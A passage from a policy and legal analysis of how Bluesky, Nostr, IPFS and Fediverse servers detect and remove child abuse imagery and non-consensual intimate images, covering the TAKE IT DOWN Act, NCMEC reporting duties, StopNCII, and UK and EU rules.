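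A data server sends no public notice when it deletes an image file. Newbold says this is deliberate, because the notices would add up to a list of hashes of abusive images. As a result, an AppView with a cached copy isn't notified that the original is gone. For the worst material, he wants the file blocked at both the data server and the content delivery network, and action taken against the post and account as well.

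### One image on somebody else's data server

Suppose Ana's account is on data server A, run by a volunteer, and she posts the known photograph from the test cases. Server A stores the file. Bluesky's relay picks up the post, its AppView indexes it, and its content delivery network fetches the image. Bluesky's software checks the image against databases of known abuse material and finds a match.

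Bluesky can withhold the post from its app, clear its cached copy, stop relaying Ana's account and report her to NCMEC. This one company's decision hides the picture from nearly everyone on the network, whereas on the Fediverse the moderators of B, C and D would each have had to act. But the file is still on A, and another AppView that reads A directly or through a different relay can show the post until its own operator acts.

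Bluesky can write to A's administrator at A's published contact address. If the administrator refuses to delete the file, Bluesky can block everything from A at its relay. This is defederation on a much larger scale, because so many people depend on that one relay, and it affects everyone whose account is on A.

Posts that Bluesky takes down can remain on their data servers. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, collected the labels that Bluesky's own labeler published in 2025 and then requested the labelled posts from those servers. They retrieved 214,079 posts that Bluesky had labelled for takedown. The label had hidden these posts in the app but left the originals on the servers. Most were not abuse imagery, and the largest group the researchers found was death wishes against political leaders.

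Until recently, Bluesky carried out all its suspensions on its data servers, according to a Bluesky developer who writes as pfrazee and was surprised to discover this. A data-server suspension blocks a person from every app on the protocol, including apps with their own rules, but it lapses if the account moves to another data server. Bluesky is switching to takedown labels for ordinary violations and will keep data-server suspensions for illegal content and network abuse. It needs both for abuse imagery, because a label can't delete a file and a data-server suspension doesn't carry over when the account moves.

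Bluesky also had no way to contact users whose accounts are hosted on independent data servers, according to Rodericks (2026) in *Introducing the moderation inbox*. It sent moderation notices by email. The inbox, which opened in beta on 30 October, delivers notices inside the Bluesky app, so it won't reach people who use a different app.

### What Bluesky reported for 2025

In its transparency report, Bluesky (2026) says its automated systems "flagged and diverted" 12,647 pieces of content for child-safety specialists in 2025. Diverting means removing an item from public access before users or ordinary moderators see it. After reviewing them, the specialists sent 5,238 reports to NCMEC. There may be fewer reports than flagged items because one report can cover several files from the same account, and because some items may have been false matches or images that US law doesn't require a company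 to report. Bluesky gives no breakdown, so these figures don't show how many flags were wrong.

The matching uses Safer, as IFTAS's pilot did. IWF, which Bluesky joined in February 2025, also supplies its list of web pages known to contain child sexual abuse material, so Bluesky can act on posts that only link to such pages. Bluesky removed 30,236 items for child-safety violations over the year. Of these, 6,502 were posts, and most of the rest were presumably accounts.

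Bluesky separately sends every uploaded image and video to Hive, an outside company whose classifier looks for nudity, gore and similar content, and software turns Hive's scores into labels. Singh and colleagues found that half of the "porn" labels appeared within 5.5 seconds of the post, while the median takedown label took 8.5 hours. The takedown figure doesn't measure how fast Bluesky removes known CSAM, because Bluesky diverts that material without waiting for review.

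The audit also checked a random sample of 1,000 posts for harmful content that the labeler had missed. The researchers judged 27 posts harmful, and Bluesky had labelled six of them. All six were among the ten harmful posts of kinds that Bluesky labels automatically. These numbers are small and cover rudeness and threats as well as sexual images, so they aren't reliable evidence about abuse imagery.

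Bluesky users filed 7,520 reports of NCII and 2,020 of deepfakes in 2025. Bluesky doesn't say how many reports it upheld or how many of the images were AI-generated. The deepfake figure may cover only part of the year, because Bluesky replaced six broad reporting categories with 39 specific ones late in 2025. At least one of the new sexual-content options arrived in November. If the deepfake option did too, the 2,020 reports came in about six weeks, a rate of roughly 17,500 a year.

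### Comparing the match rates

Bluesky's figures make it possible to compare a large company's results with those of the two Fediverse studies, IFTAS's pilot and Stanford's two-day count:

| Source | What it counted | Out of | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky, 2025 | 5,238 reports to NCMEC | 235 million media posts | 2.2 |
| Bluesky, 2025 | 12,647 diverted items | 235 million media posts | 5.4 |
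| IFTAS pilot | 53 reports to NCMEC | About 1.55 million media posts | 3.4 |
| IFTAS pilot | 80 reported files | 1.86 million media files | 4.3 |
| Stanford, 2023 | 112 matches | About 325,000 posts | 34 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because files, matches and reports are different units. The pilot averaged one and a half files per report. A Bluesky post can hold four images, so a count of posts can understate the number of files. Bluesky also scans profile pictures, and its totals would include any matches among them, although the 235 million posts don't include those pictures. Safer also offers detection methods other than hash matching, so some of Bluesky's reports may concern new images, which the pilot couldn't find.

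The first and third rows are the most comparable, since both divide the number of human-reviewed reports by the number of posts with media. The pilot's rate is about one and a half times Bluesky's, but it is based on only 53 reports. Given that and the differences above, it is poor evidence that the eight Mastodon servers had a worse problem. Stanford's rate is about 15 times Bluesky's, which differences in definition can't account for. But most of Stanford's matches came from a single server, while Bluesky's rate is an average over a whole network.

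Offenders who know that a company scans every upload have a reason to go elsewhere, so a low rate can mean that scanning deters them, that it misses much of the imagery, or that few of them used the service in the first place.

### Is Bluesky decentralized?

*Decentralised content moderation* (Friedl and Morgan, 2024) defines the term as spreading both the authority and the responsibility to moderate across several actors or institutions. Bluesky's design allows for this, but whether the company's enforcement fits the definition is disputed.

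One argument against calling Bluesky decentralized is that it hardcodes its own moderation into its app, and users can add other labelers only on top of it. According to *Bluesky, decentralisation, and the distribution of power*, an undated forum post, more than 99% of people used only infrastructure that the company owned. The author attributes this to economics, since nobody has much reason to pay for a second relay while Bluesky's is free. *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* argues that no node in a decentralized system has particular power at the center, and that Bluesky does not meet this standard.

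In *AppView-less Does Not Mean Decentralized*, Nighthaven (2026) recounts how an attack in April 2026 took down Bluesky's website, app and feeds for more than 13 hours. A separate publishing service on the same protocol kept working, but an independent app that advertised itself as needing no AppView also failed. Nighthaven concludes that people's data was spread out, but viewing it still depended on a single point.

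The other side can point to working alternatives. Bluesky counts thousands of data servers, most of them run by third parties, but that doesn't show how many users are on them. A 2025 issue of *Bluesky Report* says the first people had begun using the network without any Bluesky-owned part. By January 2026 Blacksky had its own relay, data server, moderation and app, and was building an AppView, according to plurality.leaflet.pub (2026). The same writer had earlier called Bluesky's decentralization "theater" but partly withdrew the charge. Eurosky offers accounts and an app hosted under European law, according to *The social internet, rebuilt in Europe*. Bluesky doesn't claim authority over any of these alternatives, and its *Community Guidelines* (2025) apply only to its own app.

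The first answer better describes how abuse imagery was handled in 2025. One company matched the files, reviewed them and wrote the 5,238 reports. The open protocol contributed little, and centralization is a large part of why the work got done, since a paid team with access to the databases did what most Fediverse volunteers can't. The second answer describes what the network could become. If Blacksky or Eurosky grew to millions of users, each would need its own hash lists, reviewers and arrangements with NCMEC, and a match at Bluesky wouldn't protect their users.

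Some duties might remain common to all services on a decentralized network. Keller, Husovec and Knodel (2025), in a legal comment on Bluesky's terms of service, describe a shared store of posts that would leave out known CSAM and anything that credible legal notices identify as unlawful, but keep posts that merely break one company's rules. They don't propose it as a design for Bluesky, but it separates unlawful content from rule-breaking content, which arguments about decentralization tend to conflate. Communities can reasonably differ over rudeness or nudity, and labels suit those differences well, but hardly anyone wants users to choose among labelers for CSAM.

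### Nostr: relays without a moderator

On Nostr, a user's identity is a pair of cryptographic keys that the user's own software generates. Users sign each post with their private key and send it to several relays, which store it and pass it to anyone who asks. Readers' software checks the signature, so it doesn't matter which relay a copy came from. The relays don't coordinate, and Jeong and colleagues note that the relays keep no shared record of the network's state.

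Nobody can suspend Ana's account, because no company or administrator issued it. A relay operator can refuse her posts, but she can still use other relays. *An Empirical Analysis of the Nostr Social Network* (2024), the first large study of the network, finds that Nostr is more decentralized than the traditional Fediverse and that it is hard to see where all the copies of a post are. On Mastodon, server A at least has a list of followers' servers to send a Delete message to, whereas a person who wants a post removed from Nostr can't know which relays to ask.

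Images on Nostr are easier to remove than posts. A post usually contains a link to a picture stored by a media host, which is an ordinary web service. If the host deletes the file, the link stops working on every relay at once. In *Managing CSAM (Child Sexual Abuse Material) on decentralized social media protocols*, the Nostr developer Rabble singled out relay operators and media hosts as potentially liable. One host, Nostr.build, already had a moderation team, and Rabble warned that others would have to act or risk losing their domain names, as some Mastodon servers had.

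Enforcement on Nostr therefore depends heavily on a few hosts that have staff, a domain and something to lose. A host can check uploads against a hash database, just as an image site can. If Ana picks a host that doesn't care, the remaining options are to contact each relay separately or go to the police.

### IPFS: a file stays until every host drops it

Some networks keep posts on a blockchain, a shared ledger that nobody can easily edit. Storing pictures there costs too much, so many of these networks put them in the InterPlanetary File System (IPFS), as Jeong and colleagues explain. IPFS is a peer-to-peer system of about 30,000 computers, called nodes. It identifies each file by a cryptographic hash called a content identifier, and an index records which nodes can supply the file. Most people reach IPFS through a gateway, a website that fetches files from the nodes and passes them to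 an ordinary browser.

Deleting a file from one IPFS node doesn't remove it from other nodes that have it. Protocol Labs, the company that contributes most to IPFS, has therefore published a denylist, Bad Bits, since 2021. Anyone can email a takedown request, and if reviewers at the company accept it, they add the file to the list. Each entry is a hash of the content identifier, so an operator can check whether a requested file is listed but can't use the list as a directory of abusive files. Each gateway operator decides whether to apply the list.

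Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2024), in *Guardians of the Galaxy*, tested how many public IPFS gateways block listed files. Every day in January 2024 they requested a sample of 5,000 such files, asking only for the response headers to avoid downloading anything. Gateways run by Protocol Labs blocked nearly all of them, while those run by large content delivery companies blocked about 18%. The IPFS software has let individual nodes apply blocklists since version 0.24, but the researchers saw little uptake. *Hello, won't you tell me your name?* (2025) found that Protocol Labs still applied the list as policy only on the gateways it managed.

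Operators may have a good reason for not using Bad Bits. About 88% of the listed files that the researchers could obtain were there for copyright reasons, many of them academic books and articles, and the list gives no reasons for its entries. An operator who wants to block child abuse and phishing but not textbooks can't pick out the right entries. Sokoto and colleagues recommend adding reasons and separate lists for different jurisdictions. Fediverse blocklists have the same weakness, and a separate CSAM list looks like an easy remedy because it would give operators much less to object to.

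The study found that Protocol Labs usually acted on a request within a day, but files had circulated for 713 days on average before it listed them. That average mostly reflects how long publishers took to complain about books. Suspected CSAM made up less than 0.01% of the files, or fewer than 37, but this counts only what people reported to Protocol Labs, not everything on IPFS. The researchers avoided downloading anything reported as CSAM. They sent hashes of the other images to IWF, which recognized three, all drawings.

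The number of copies also grows. Fewer than 0.1% of the listed files had only one host during the study, and by its end most had between five and ten. Some of those records may have been out of date, since one of the indexes doesn't clear old entries, but taking a file down from one host would seldom have been enough to remove it.

### Content that crosses a bridge

A bridge is a service that republishes posts from one network on another, so that a Bluesky user can follow someone on Mastodon, for example. Bluesky's report mentions bridges in connection with influence operations, whose organizers ran accounts on outside platforms and used bridges to bring the posts in. The company says it can act on bridged content within its own network, but that such content is harder to detect and attribute. It gives no figures, and nobody seems to have counted the abuse images that arrive this way.

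Suppose a bridge carries Ana's post from Mastodon server A to Bluesky. Bluesky's scanning can catch the known photograph, which many Fediverse servers can't do. Removing the photograph affects only Bluesky's copy, and the company's report to NCMEC would describe the bridged account, not the one Ana opened on A. If A's moderator deletes the original instead, Bluesky's copy disappears only if the bridge translates the Delete message and the receiving services act on it.

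Bluesky accounts bridged to Mastodon appear there under the bridge's domain. A Mastodon administrator can suspend a single bridged account, but if she blocks the whole domain, her users lose everyone they follow through the bridge, even though the bridge's operator may never have seen the offending image.

### The four test cases

Bluesky handles the known photograph best, because one match hides it from nearly the whole network, even when the file is stored on a data server that Bluesky doesn't control. On Nostr, the result depends on whether the media host checks its uploads. On IPFS, anyone who identifies the photograph can have Protocol Labs block it on its own gateways, but has to persuade everyone else separately.

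Bluesky's hash check misses the generated image, as a Mastodon server's would. Hive's classifier may label it "porn" within seconds, but that label is meant for lawful adult content and only hides the post from users who haven't chosen to see such material. Users who have can still see the image until somebody reports it, unless Safer's other methods flag it first. Bluesky gives child-safety reports high priority, and its decision on a report applies to all its users.

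The same label is a poor remedy for the woman in the altered photograph, because people who have asked for pornography can still see the image. She needs a takedown. Unlike a victim on Mastodon, she can complain to one company that has a reporting option for this kind of abuse, but she still has to persuade A's administrator to delete the file.

Bluesky could handle the drawing with a tool that the Fediverse lacks. It runs separate labelers for Germany, Brazil, Turkey, India and Russia, which apply to anyone connecting from those countries and which users can't switch off. Singh and colleagues found only 115 labels from them, none from the Indian or Russian ones. A similar labeler for Britain could hide the drawing there and leave it visible in Japan, without B's administrator having to store it first. Bluesky may not want to treat the two countries differently, since it has sought the IWF's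 hashes of cartoon imagery for the whole service.

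## Removing non-consensual images on request

Suppose Ana posts a photograph of Ruth, a former colleague, altered to show her in a sexual scene. To a moderator, it looks like a lawful adult picture. No hash list contains it, and a classifier can detect nudity but not Ruth's lack of consent, so somebody has to complain, usually Ruth. Since 19 May 2026, US law has required websites to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows.

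### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes a crime

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove such images on request. The criminal provision took effect when the president signed the Act on 19 May 2025, while platforms were given a year to prepare for the removal requirement.

To convict Ana, prosecutors would have to prove that she used an online service to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult. They would also have to prove each of the following:

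- Ruth did not consent to its publication.
- Ruth had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The image is not a matter of public concern.
- Ana intended to harm Ruth, or the publication did harm her psychologically, financially or in her reputation.

Publishing a forgery carries up to two years in prison, and threatening to publish one in order to intimidate or extort carries up to 18 months. A person's consent to the making of an image does not count as consent to its publication.

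A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with AI or other technology, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from an authentic one. The victim's face need not appear, because a birthmark can be enough to identify them. Even an explicit cartoon of the victim would not qualify. A realistic picture with "made with AI" printed across it is harder to classify, because the test is how the image looks "as a whole".

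The Act also doesn't define "publish". In the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal briefing for Congress, Victoria Killion suggests that a court might not count a message to one person as publishing. At least one federal court has interpreted the word more broadly in a different law, applying it to Twitter's direct messages. A Mastodon direct message therefore might or might not count as published under the Act.

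### What a valid request contains

Ruth's request has to be in writing and include four things:

1. her signature, which can be electronic
2. enough information for the platform to identify and find the image
3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, with any information that would help the platform to judge this
4. her contact details

Somebody she has authorized can sign and send it for her.

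Mastodon's ordinary reporting system doesn't collect all of this. When a user on server D forwards a report to server A, it arrives in D's name, without the person's signature or contact details, so it probably doesn't start the 48-hour deadline. A server needs a separate form or email address, and the Act requires a plain-language notice explaining how to use it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this part of the Act, also tells platforms to accept requests from people without accounts. In its business guide, it recommends giving each request a tracking number. The Act doesn't mention tracking numbers, and *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the tracking-number advice as going beyond the plain text.

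After receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period, it must "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The wording is awkward because a platform doesn't need to identify copies it already knows about. The FTC takes it to mean that platforms must look for duplicates, and that the person who made the request needn't report each one.

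The Act's requirement to remove "identical" copies leaves a large gap, because a resized copy is a different file, even though a perceptual hash would recognize it. The Act also doesn't require platforms to stop someone from uploading the image again. The FTC only suggests that they consider using hashes for this. IFTAS's *Take It Down Act 2025 (USA)*, a guide for Fediverse moderators, lists preventing re-uploads as a requirement, which is good practice but not in the statute.

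A more basic question is whether the removal duty covers altered images at all. The criminal part of the Act treats "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal part mentions only the first. The Congressional Research Service explains that a court could therefore conclude that platforms may leave forgeries up. A court could also conclude the opposite, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. The second reading seems much stronger, since the Act's full title includes the phrase "Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites and Networks" and the FTC already applies the duty to AI-generated images. But an administrator who refused Ruth's request could still argue that the duty does not cover forgeries.

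### Which servers the Act covers

The removal duty applies to any website, app or online service that "serves the public" and primarily provides a forum for user-generated content. Email and broadband providers are exempt. The definition has no minimum number of users and no exception for services that make no money.

The FTC normally has little power over nonprofits, but Congress explicitly gave it power to enforce the removal duty against them. A nonprofit that runs a public Mastodon server in the United States is therefore covered. An individual volunteer who runs one is almost certainly covered too, because the FTC's ordinary powers extend to "persons" as well as companies, though a hobbyist might argue that running a free server isn't commerce.

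IFTAS is therefore right that a service's size doesn't matter, but its summary is a little too broad. It describes any service that lets people upload and share content as covered, omitting the condition that the service be public. A family's own server, with registration closed and no public pages, probably doesn't serve the public. A one-person server whose posts anyone can read is harder to classify.

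Each server also seems to count as a separate service. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan write in *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* that the duty appears to apply service by service, but that it is unclear how broadly the FTC will interpret "service". A single request to the non-profit behind Mastodon might cover both of its servers, or Ruth might need to send two. Thousands of servers with different owners would not count as one service under any reading.

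### Enforcement since May 2026

A platform that fails to reasonably comply faces civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In the week before enforcement began, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 companies to remind them of the deadline, including Meta, Reddit, Discord, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026). Meta is the only recipient that runs a large network connected to the Fediverse (Threads). Neither Bluesky nor any Mastodon server is on the published list, but not receiving a letter doesn't exempt a platform.

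On 20 May, one day after enforcement started, the FTC (2026) warned 12 companies whose tools turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. It said they appeared to offer victims no way to request removal. According to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026), the agency did not name the companies publicly, so outsiders can't check whether they have complied.

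The FTC does not seem to have announced a case against any platform since then. Its most recent step was a September notice, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs people to a complaints site, TakeItDown.ftc.gov. The Justice Department has meanwhile seized the domains of sites that published such images.

If the FTC sues, the platform may rely on Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from many claims over what their users post. The Congressional Research Service notes that the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't address how the two laws interact. The FTC could argue that the newer Act implicitly overrides the older one because the removal duty would otherwise have little effect, but no court seems to have decided this.

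### One image on forty servers

Suppose forty servers hold Ruth's picture. Server A, where Ana posted it, is in the United States and has sent it to 29 servers where Ana has followers. Another ten got it through boosts, and A has no record of those copies.

Ruth finds the picture on A and sends a request there on Monday morning. What happens next depends on the software and on luck, but a fairly good week might look like this:

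| Time | What happens | Servers still holding the image |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Ruth sends A a valid request, and A's 48 hours begin | 40 |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | A deletes the post and sends a Delete message to 29 servers; 24 of them obey it | 15 |
| Wednesday, 09:00 | A's deadline passes | 15 |
| Wednesday, 20:00 | Ruth's friends have found six more copies; she sends six requests, and six new clocks start | 15 |
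| Friday, 20:00 | Four of the six servers have deleted the image, and two have not | 11 |

A has done what the Act clearly requires. It can't delete files on machines it doesn't control, so the duty to remove identical copies can hardly extend to copies on those machines.

Of the 15 servers left on Tuesday, three run software that ignores Delete messages, two were offline too long, and ten never got one. None of them has broken the Act, because the 48 hours start only when a platform receives a valid request from Ruth or somebody acting for her. A Delete message from A doesn't qualify because it has no signature or statement about consent. It doesn't show that anybody complained, either. If a server obeys the message, the image is gone from that server. Otherwise, Ruth or somebody acting for her has to send that server a request.

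Nine copies remain because nobody has found them, so the deadline for removing them never starts. The law relies on Ruth knowing where the picture is. On a central platform she would report it once, and the company would have to look for duplicates. On a decentralized network she has to search for them herself, possibly on servers where she has no account, and look at the image again each time. A could help by telling her which 29 servers it contacted, but the Act doesn't require that. The Act lets an authorized person act for her, so a charity or lawyer could also search and send all the requests.

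One of the two servers that missed Friday's deadline is American. Ruth can report it to the FTC, which accepts up to five images in one complaint if they are all on the same platform. If ten servers had ignored her, she would have needed ten complaints. A complaint doesn't remove the images by itself, and the FTC tells victims that only platforms can remove them.

The other server is abroad. IFTAS expects even foreign servers to comply if they have American users or send content that reaches Americans. Almost every open Mastodon server meets the second condition, so this reading would extend the Act to most of the Fediverse. The Act itself doesn't mention foreign servers. The FTC has some authority over foreign conduct that injures Americans, but it seems unlikely to use it against a volunteer running a server in Osaka. IFTAS also notes that a foreign server may depend on an American hosting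 company or payment processor, which could put pressure on it. Otherwise, Ruth has to rely on the server's own rules and local law, which in Britain makes sharing the picture a crime.

Starting with A is still the right choice because other servers fetch a post from its home server. After A deletes the original, the copy on the server abroad stays visible to people there, but boosts can't spread it to servers that don't have it. For it to spread further, somebody would have to save it and upload it again. If A had refused, Ruth would have needed to make forty requests.

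### StopNCII and NCMEC's Take It Down service

Hash matching could find the nine copies that Ruth can't find herself. StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, accepts hashes from adults who fear that somebody has shared or will share their intimate images. Ruth selects the picture on her phone or computer, and the software computes its hash there. Only the hash goes to StopNCII, which passes it to participating companies. According to SWGfL, a company that finds a matching file on its service checks it under its own policy and may remove it.

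Take It Down, which NCMEC runs, works similarly for images of people under 18. It is separate from the Take It Down Act and the FTC's complaints site. The hash goes on a list that participating companies can use to scan public or unencrypted services. People can submit hashes anonymously, so NCMEC can't notify them when a company finds the image.

Both services require the victim to have a copy of the file, which is a serious limitation for fakes. Somebody who took an intimate photograph of herself usually has it already, but Ruth never had the picture Ana generated and would have to save it first. A teenager whose classmates are sharing a fake may have seen it only on somebody else's phone, and NCMEC tells people not to download an image in order to submit it. That advice is sensible, since downloading the image could be a crime, but it leaves her without this option. Ruth would also have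 to repeat the process for each new picture Ana generates.

| | Request under the Act | StopNCII | NCMEC's Take It Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone the image identifies, or someone acting for them | Adults | People whose image shows them under 18 |
| What they provide | The image's location, a statement, a signature and contact details | A hash | A hash |
| Where it works | The platform that receives the request | Participating services | Participating services |
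| Copies nobody has found | Only identical ones on the same platform | Yes | Yes |
| Obligation to remove | Within 48 hours | Under the company's own policy | Under the company's own policy, unless another law applies |

By November 2025, StopNCII had been running for four years and its hashes were protecting two million images, 97% more than in 2024. UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reports these figures and lists Bluesky as a new participant, joining Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Reddit. A victim can therefore submit one hash and have some protection on most of the biggest networks.

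StopNCII now has a lighter form of membership that, according to *Approved Participants*, lets services use the matching technology without the commitments of a full partner. This looks suitable for small services, but no volunteer-run Mastodon server in the Fediverse is known to have joined. Until some do, Ruth's hash will find none of the nine missing copies. A shared scanner like the one IFTAS ran could let many servers benefit from one membership.

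Adding StopNCII's hashes to a shared scanner would also create new review work. Unlike IWF staff, StopNCII staff by design never see the pictures, so they can't confirm that a picture is intimate or that it shows the person who submitted its hash. In principle, somebody could submit the hash of a newspaper photograph. Participating platforms therefore have to look at each match before acting on it, and on a small server a volunteer would have to examine a stranger's intimate pictures.

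### The other test cases

The Act adds less in the other three test cases. For the known photograph of a child, the victim or an authorized person can request removal, but possessing the image is already a crime, and server operators should delete it without waiting for a request. The Take It Down service can help when a young person's image hasn't yet reached an official hash list. The generated image and the drawing of an invented character show nobody who exists, so no identifiable person can request removal or submit a hash.

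### False requests and hasty removals

The main objection to the removal process is that people will use it against lawful images. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that NCII is a serious and gendered harm but calls the Act "a weapon of mass censorship". IFTAS expects abusers to target LGBTQ+ people, journalists and political dissidents, and to misrepresent consensual or educational pictures as NCII. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which advocates for victims and had long campaigned for a federal crime of this kind, welcomed the Act's criminal provisions but objected to the removal process.

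The critics have a good case based on the Act's text. To convict, prosecutors must show that the image isn't a matter of public concern and that the person depicted hadn't voluntarily exposed themselves in public. The removal process has neither condition. A woman photographed at a topless protest could later demand that a server's operator delete the picture, even though publishing it was no crime. The Act doesn't require the platform to notify whoever posted the image, and it provides no appeal.

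American copyright law also makes platforms remove material on request, but it has two safeguards against misuse that the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacks. The person who posted the material can contest the removal, and anyone who makes a knowingly false claim is liable.

The law's incentives also favour deletion. A platform that removes a lawful image in good faith because it looks unlawful isn't liable, but one that wrongly keeps an image up risks the penalty. A volunteer might think there is only a 5% chance that a request is genuine, and a 10% chance that the FTC would impose the full penalty if it is. Keeping the picture up would then have an expected cost of about $265, while deleting it would cost nothing. A company can pay a lawyer to examine doubtful cases, but a volunteer who reads the request with half of the 48 hours gone will probably just delete the picture.

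On the Fediverse, the damage from a false request depends on which server receives it. If it goes to a remote server, only the people on that server lose the picture. If it goes to the home server, the Delete message also removes most other copies, and the users of those servers get no explanation. In the forty-server example, one false request to A would have removed the picture from 25 servers. The poster can at least move to a server with a more careful administrator and post the picture again, which is harder after a ban from Instagram.

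More than 120 companies and organizations endorsed the Act, including Meta and Google. Ferguson argues that it finally gives victims, especially children, "recourse against digital exploitation and extortion". Supporters can also point out that the text limits removals. A request has to be signed and explain why the image is non-consensual, and platforms need only comply "reasonably", so a moderator can refuse to delete a picture that plainly isn't intimate. They can add that a platform can restore a lawful picture removed by mistake, whereas Ruth can't make her colleagues forget what they saw. Six state supreme courts have upheld laws against publishing such images, though the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act differs from those laws mainly in its removal process.

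The supporters have the better argument about Ruth's picture. It has no public value, and deleting it would do little harm even if she were lying. The argument is much weaker for people who publish lawful sexual images of themselves or others, including many queer users and sex workers, because any of those images could attract a false request that a volunteer can't easily identify. Support from Meta and Google doesn't show that volunteers can handle these requests, since both companies can afford staff to check them.

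Notifying the poster and offering an appeal would remove much of this risk without slowing the first removal. IFTAS recommends offering appeals where feasible, recording doubtful cases, and watching for coordinated reporting campaigns. It is too early to know how often people abuse the removal process, and this may stay unknown because the Act doesn't require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how many turn out to be false.

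## Legal duties of operators and enforcement from outside

Ruth's request starts a 48-hour deadline for each server that receives it. Other laws apply to server operators even if nobody complains, and the amount of work they require from a volunteer with a few hundred users varies widely. American law mostly requires operators to report child abuse images they know about. British law requires a written risk assessment in advance, and the European Commission wants to add age checks.

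### The United States: a duty to report, but not to search

*Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a section of the U.S. Code, sets no minimum size for providers, so it covers server C with 300 accounts as well as Facebook. A provider that gains "actual knowledge" of an apparent child pornography offence must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The report must include the provider's contact details and the facts. Information about the person who posted the image is optional, as are the file and its hash, though sending both the file and the hash is good practice.

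A provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report faces a fine. U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) raised the maximum for providers with fewer than 100 million monthly users to $600,000 for a first failure and $850,000 for later ones. C therefore faces the same maximum fines as companies thousands of times its size. Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a legal database current to 2026, shows the same amounts still in force.

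The 2024 law also extended the time a provider must preserve reported material from 90 days to a year. The provider has to store it securely, limit who can open it and follow the federal government's Cybersecurity Framework, which is demanding for an operator who rents a single server. Except in cases of misconduct, the law protects providers from lawsuits and criminal charges over reporting and preserving the material, which would otherwise be risky to keep.

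The statute expressly does not require providers to monitor users or scan for abuse images. This matters partly because the Fourth Amendment limits government searches. If the law forced companies to search, defendants could argue that the companies were acting for the police and that courts should exclude the evidence.

Whether a person looked at the file can also matter in court. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that police needed a warrant to open files that Google had reported from a hash match without an employee viewing them. The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in *United States v. Miller* (2020). If a volunteer spares herself by reporting a match without looking at the file, investigators in some states may therefore need a warrant to open it, which seems an acceptable burden.

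The duty applies differently to the four test cases:

| Image | Must C report it to NCMEC? |
|---|---|
| Known photograph | Yes, once C knows about it |
| Generated image | C should assume so, because a moderator can't tell whether the child is real |
| Altered photograph of an adult | No |
| Drawing | Apparently not, because the list of offences omits section 1466A, the obscenity law that covers drawings |

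US law requires operators to report abuse images only if they know about them, so an operator who never looks may have no duty to report. *Labour pains* (Spencer-Smith and Tomaz, 2025), which draws on interviews with seven servers, reports that Mastodon.uno, the largest Italian-speaking server, stopped removing rule-breaking messages for two to three months when users flooded in from Twitter in 2022. An American server that did the same would not have broken the reporting law unless someone had told it about an abuse image. Courts can treat deliberate blindness as knowledge, but that doesn't cover a volunteer who is too overwhelmed to check.

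### Britain: a risk assessment for every service

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services that let users share content with each other and have links to the UK, wherever the operator lives. It has no general exemption for small or non-commercial services. Since March 2025, operators have had to assess in writing how likely users are to encounter illegal content, including CSAM and intimate images shared without consent, and take proportionate steps to reduce the risk. They must also remove illegal content quickly once they know about it, give people a way to report it and complain about decisions, keep records, and assess whether children are likely to use the service. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

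Ofcom, which enforces the Act, bases its recommended measures on a service's size and risk. Its first codes of practice called for hash matching on high-risk services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users, medium- or high-risk services with more than seven million, and high-risk file-sharing services of any size. The Fediverse has about 1.1 million monthly active users worldwide, so an ordinary Mastodon server falls far below both user thresholds.

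A careful administrator of a small server can probably do the paperwork in a few days. The maximum fine probably frightens volunteers more, because it has no relation to what they could pay, though Ofcom has to keep penalties proportionate.

### The European Union: an exemption now, and a proposal without one

Hof (2026) explains in *The Platform, Singular* that the EU's Digital Services Act exempts small platforms from most of the obligations it puts on the largest ones. Small platforms are those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. They don't need to publish transparency reports or run the formal appeals process required of larger platforms. They still have to accept notices of illegal content, explain their removals to the people affected, and tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

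It is unclear whether the Act covers hobby servers, because it applies to services "normally provided for remuneration" and many volunteers charge nothing. Regulators do pay attention to the better-known servers. Mastodon had several exchanges with the German Federal Network Agency about compliance in the first half of 2026, according to Kollmann's *Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers*. These exchanges influenced its new terms for mastodon.social and mastodon.online, which took effect on 31 August. Mastodon needed a pro bono lawyer, a commercial law firm and a round of public comments to write them. An update planned for December is to explain how to report illegal content and how appeals work.

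The proposed EU KIDS Act, which the Commission published in the autumn of 2026, would go much further, though it concerns children's use of online services and not abuse imagery directly. Children under 15 could not have their own social media accounts, though 13- and 14-year-olds could use one under a parent's supervision. The Commission refused to exempt small and micro enterprises because they "may equally provide harms to minors", and admitted that it can't estimate their costs.

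Under the proposal, only people whom a minor had accepted could see the minor's posts and account details by default. This would make it harder for strangers to collect the ordinary photographs that people turn into fakes.

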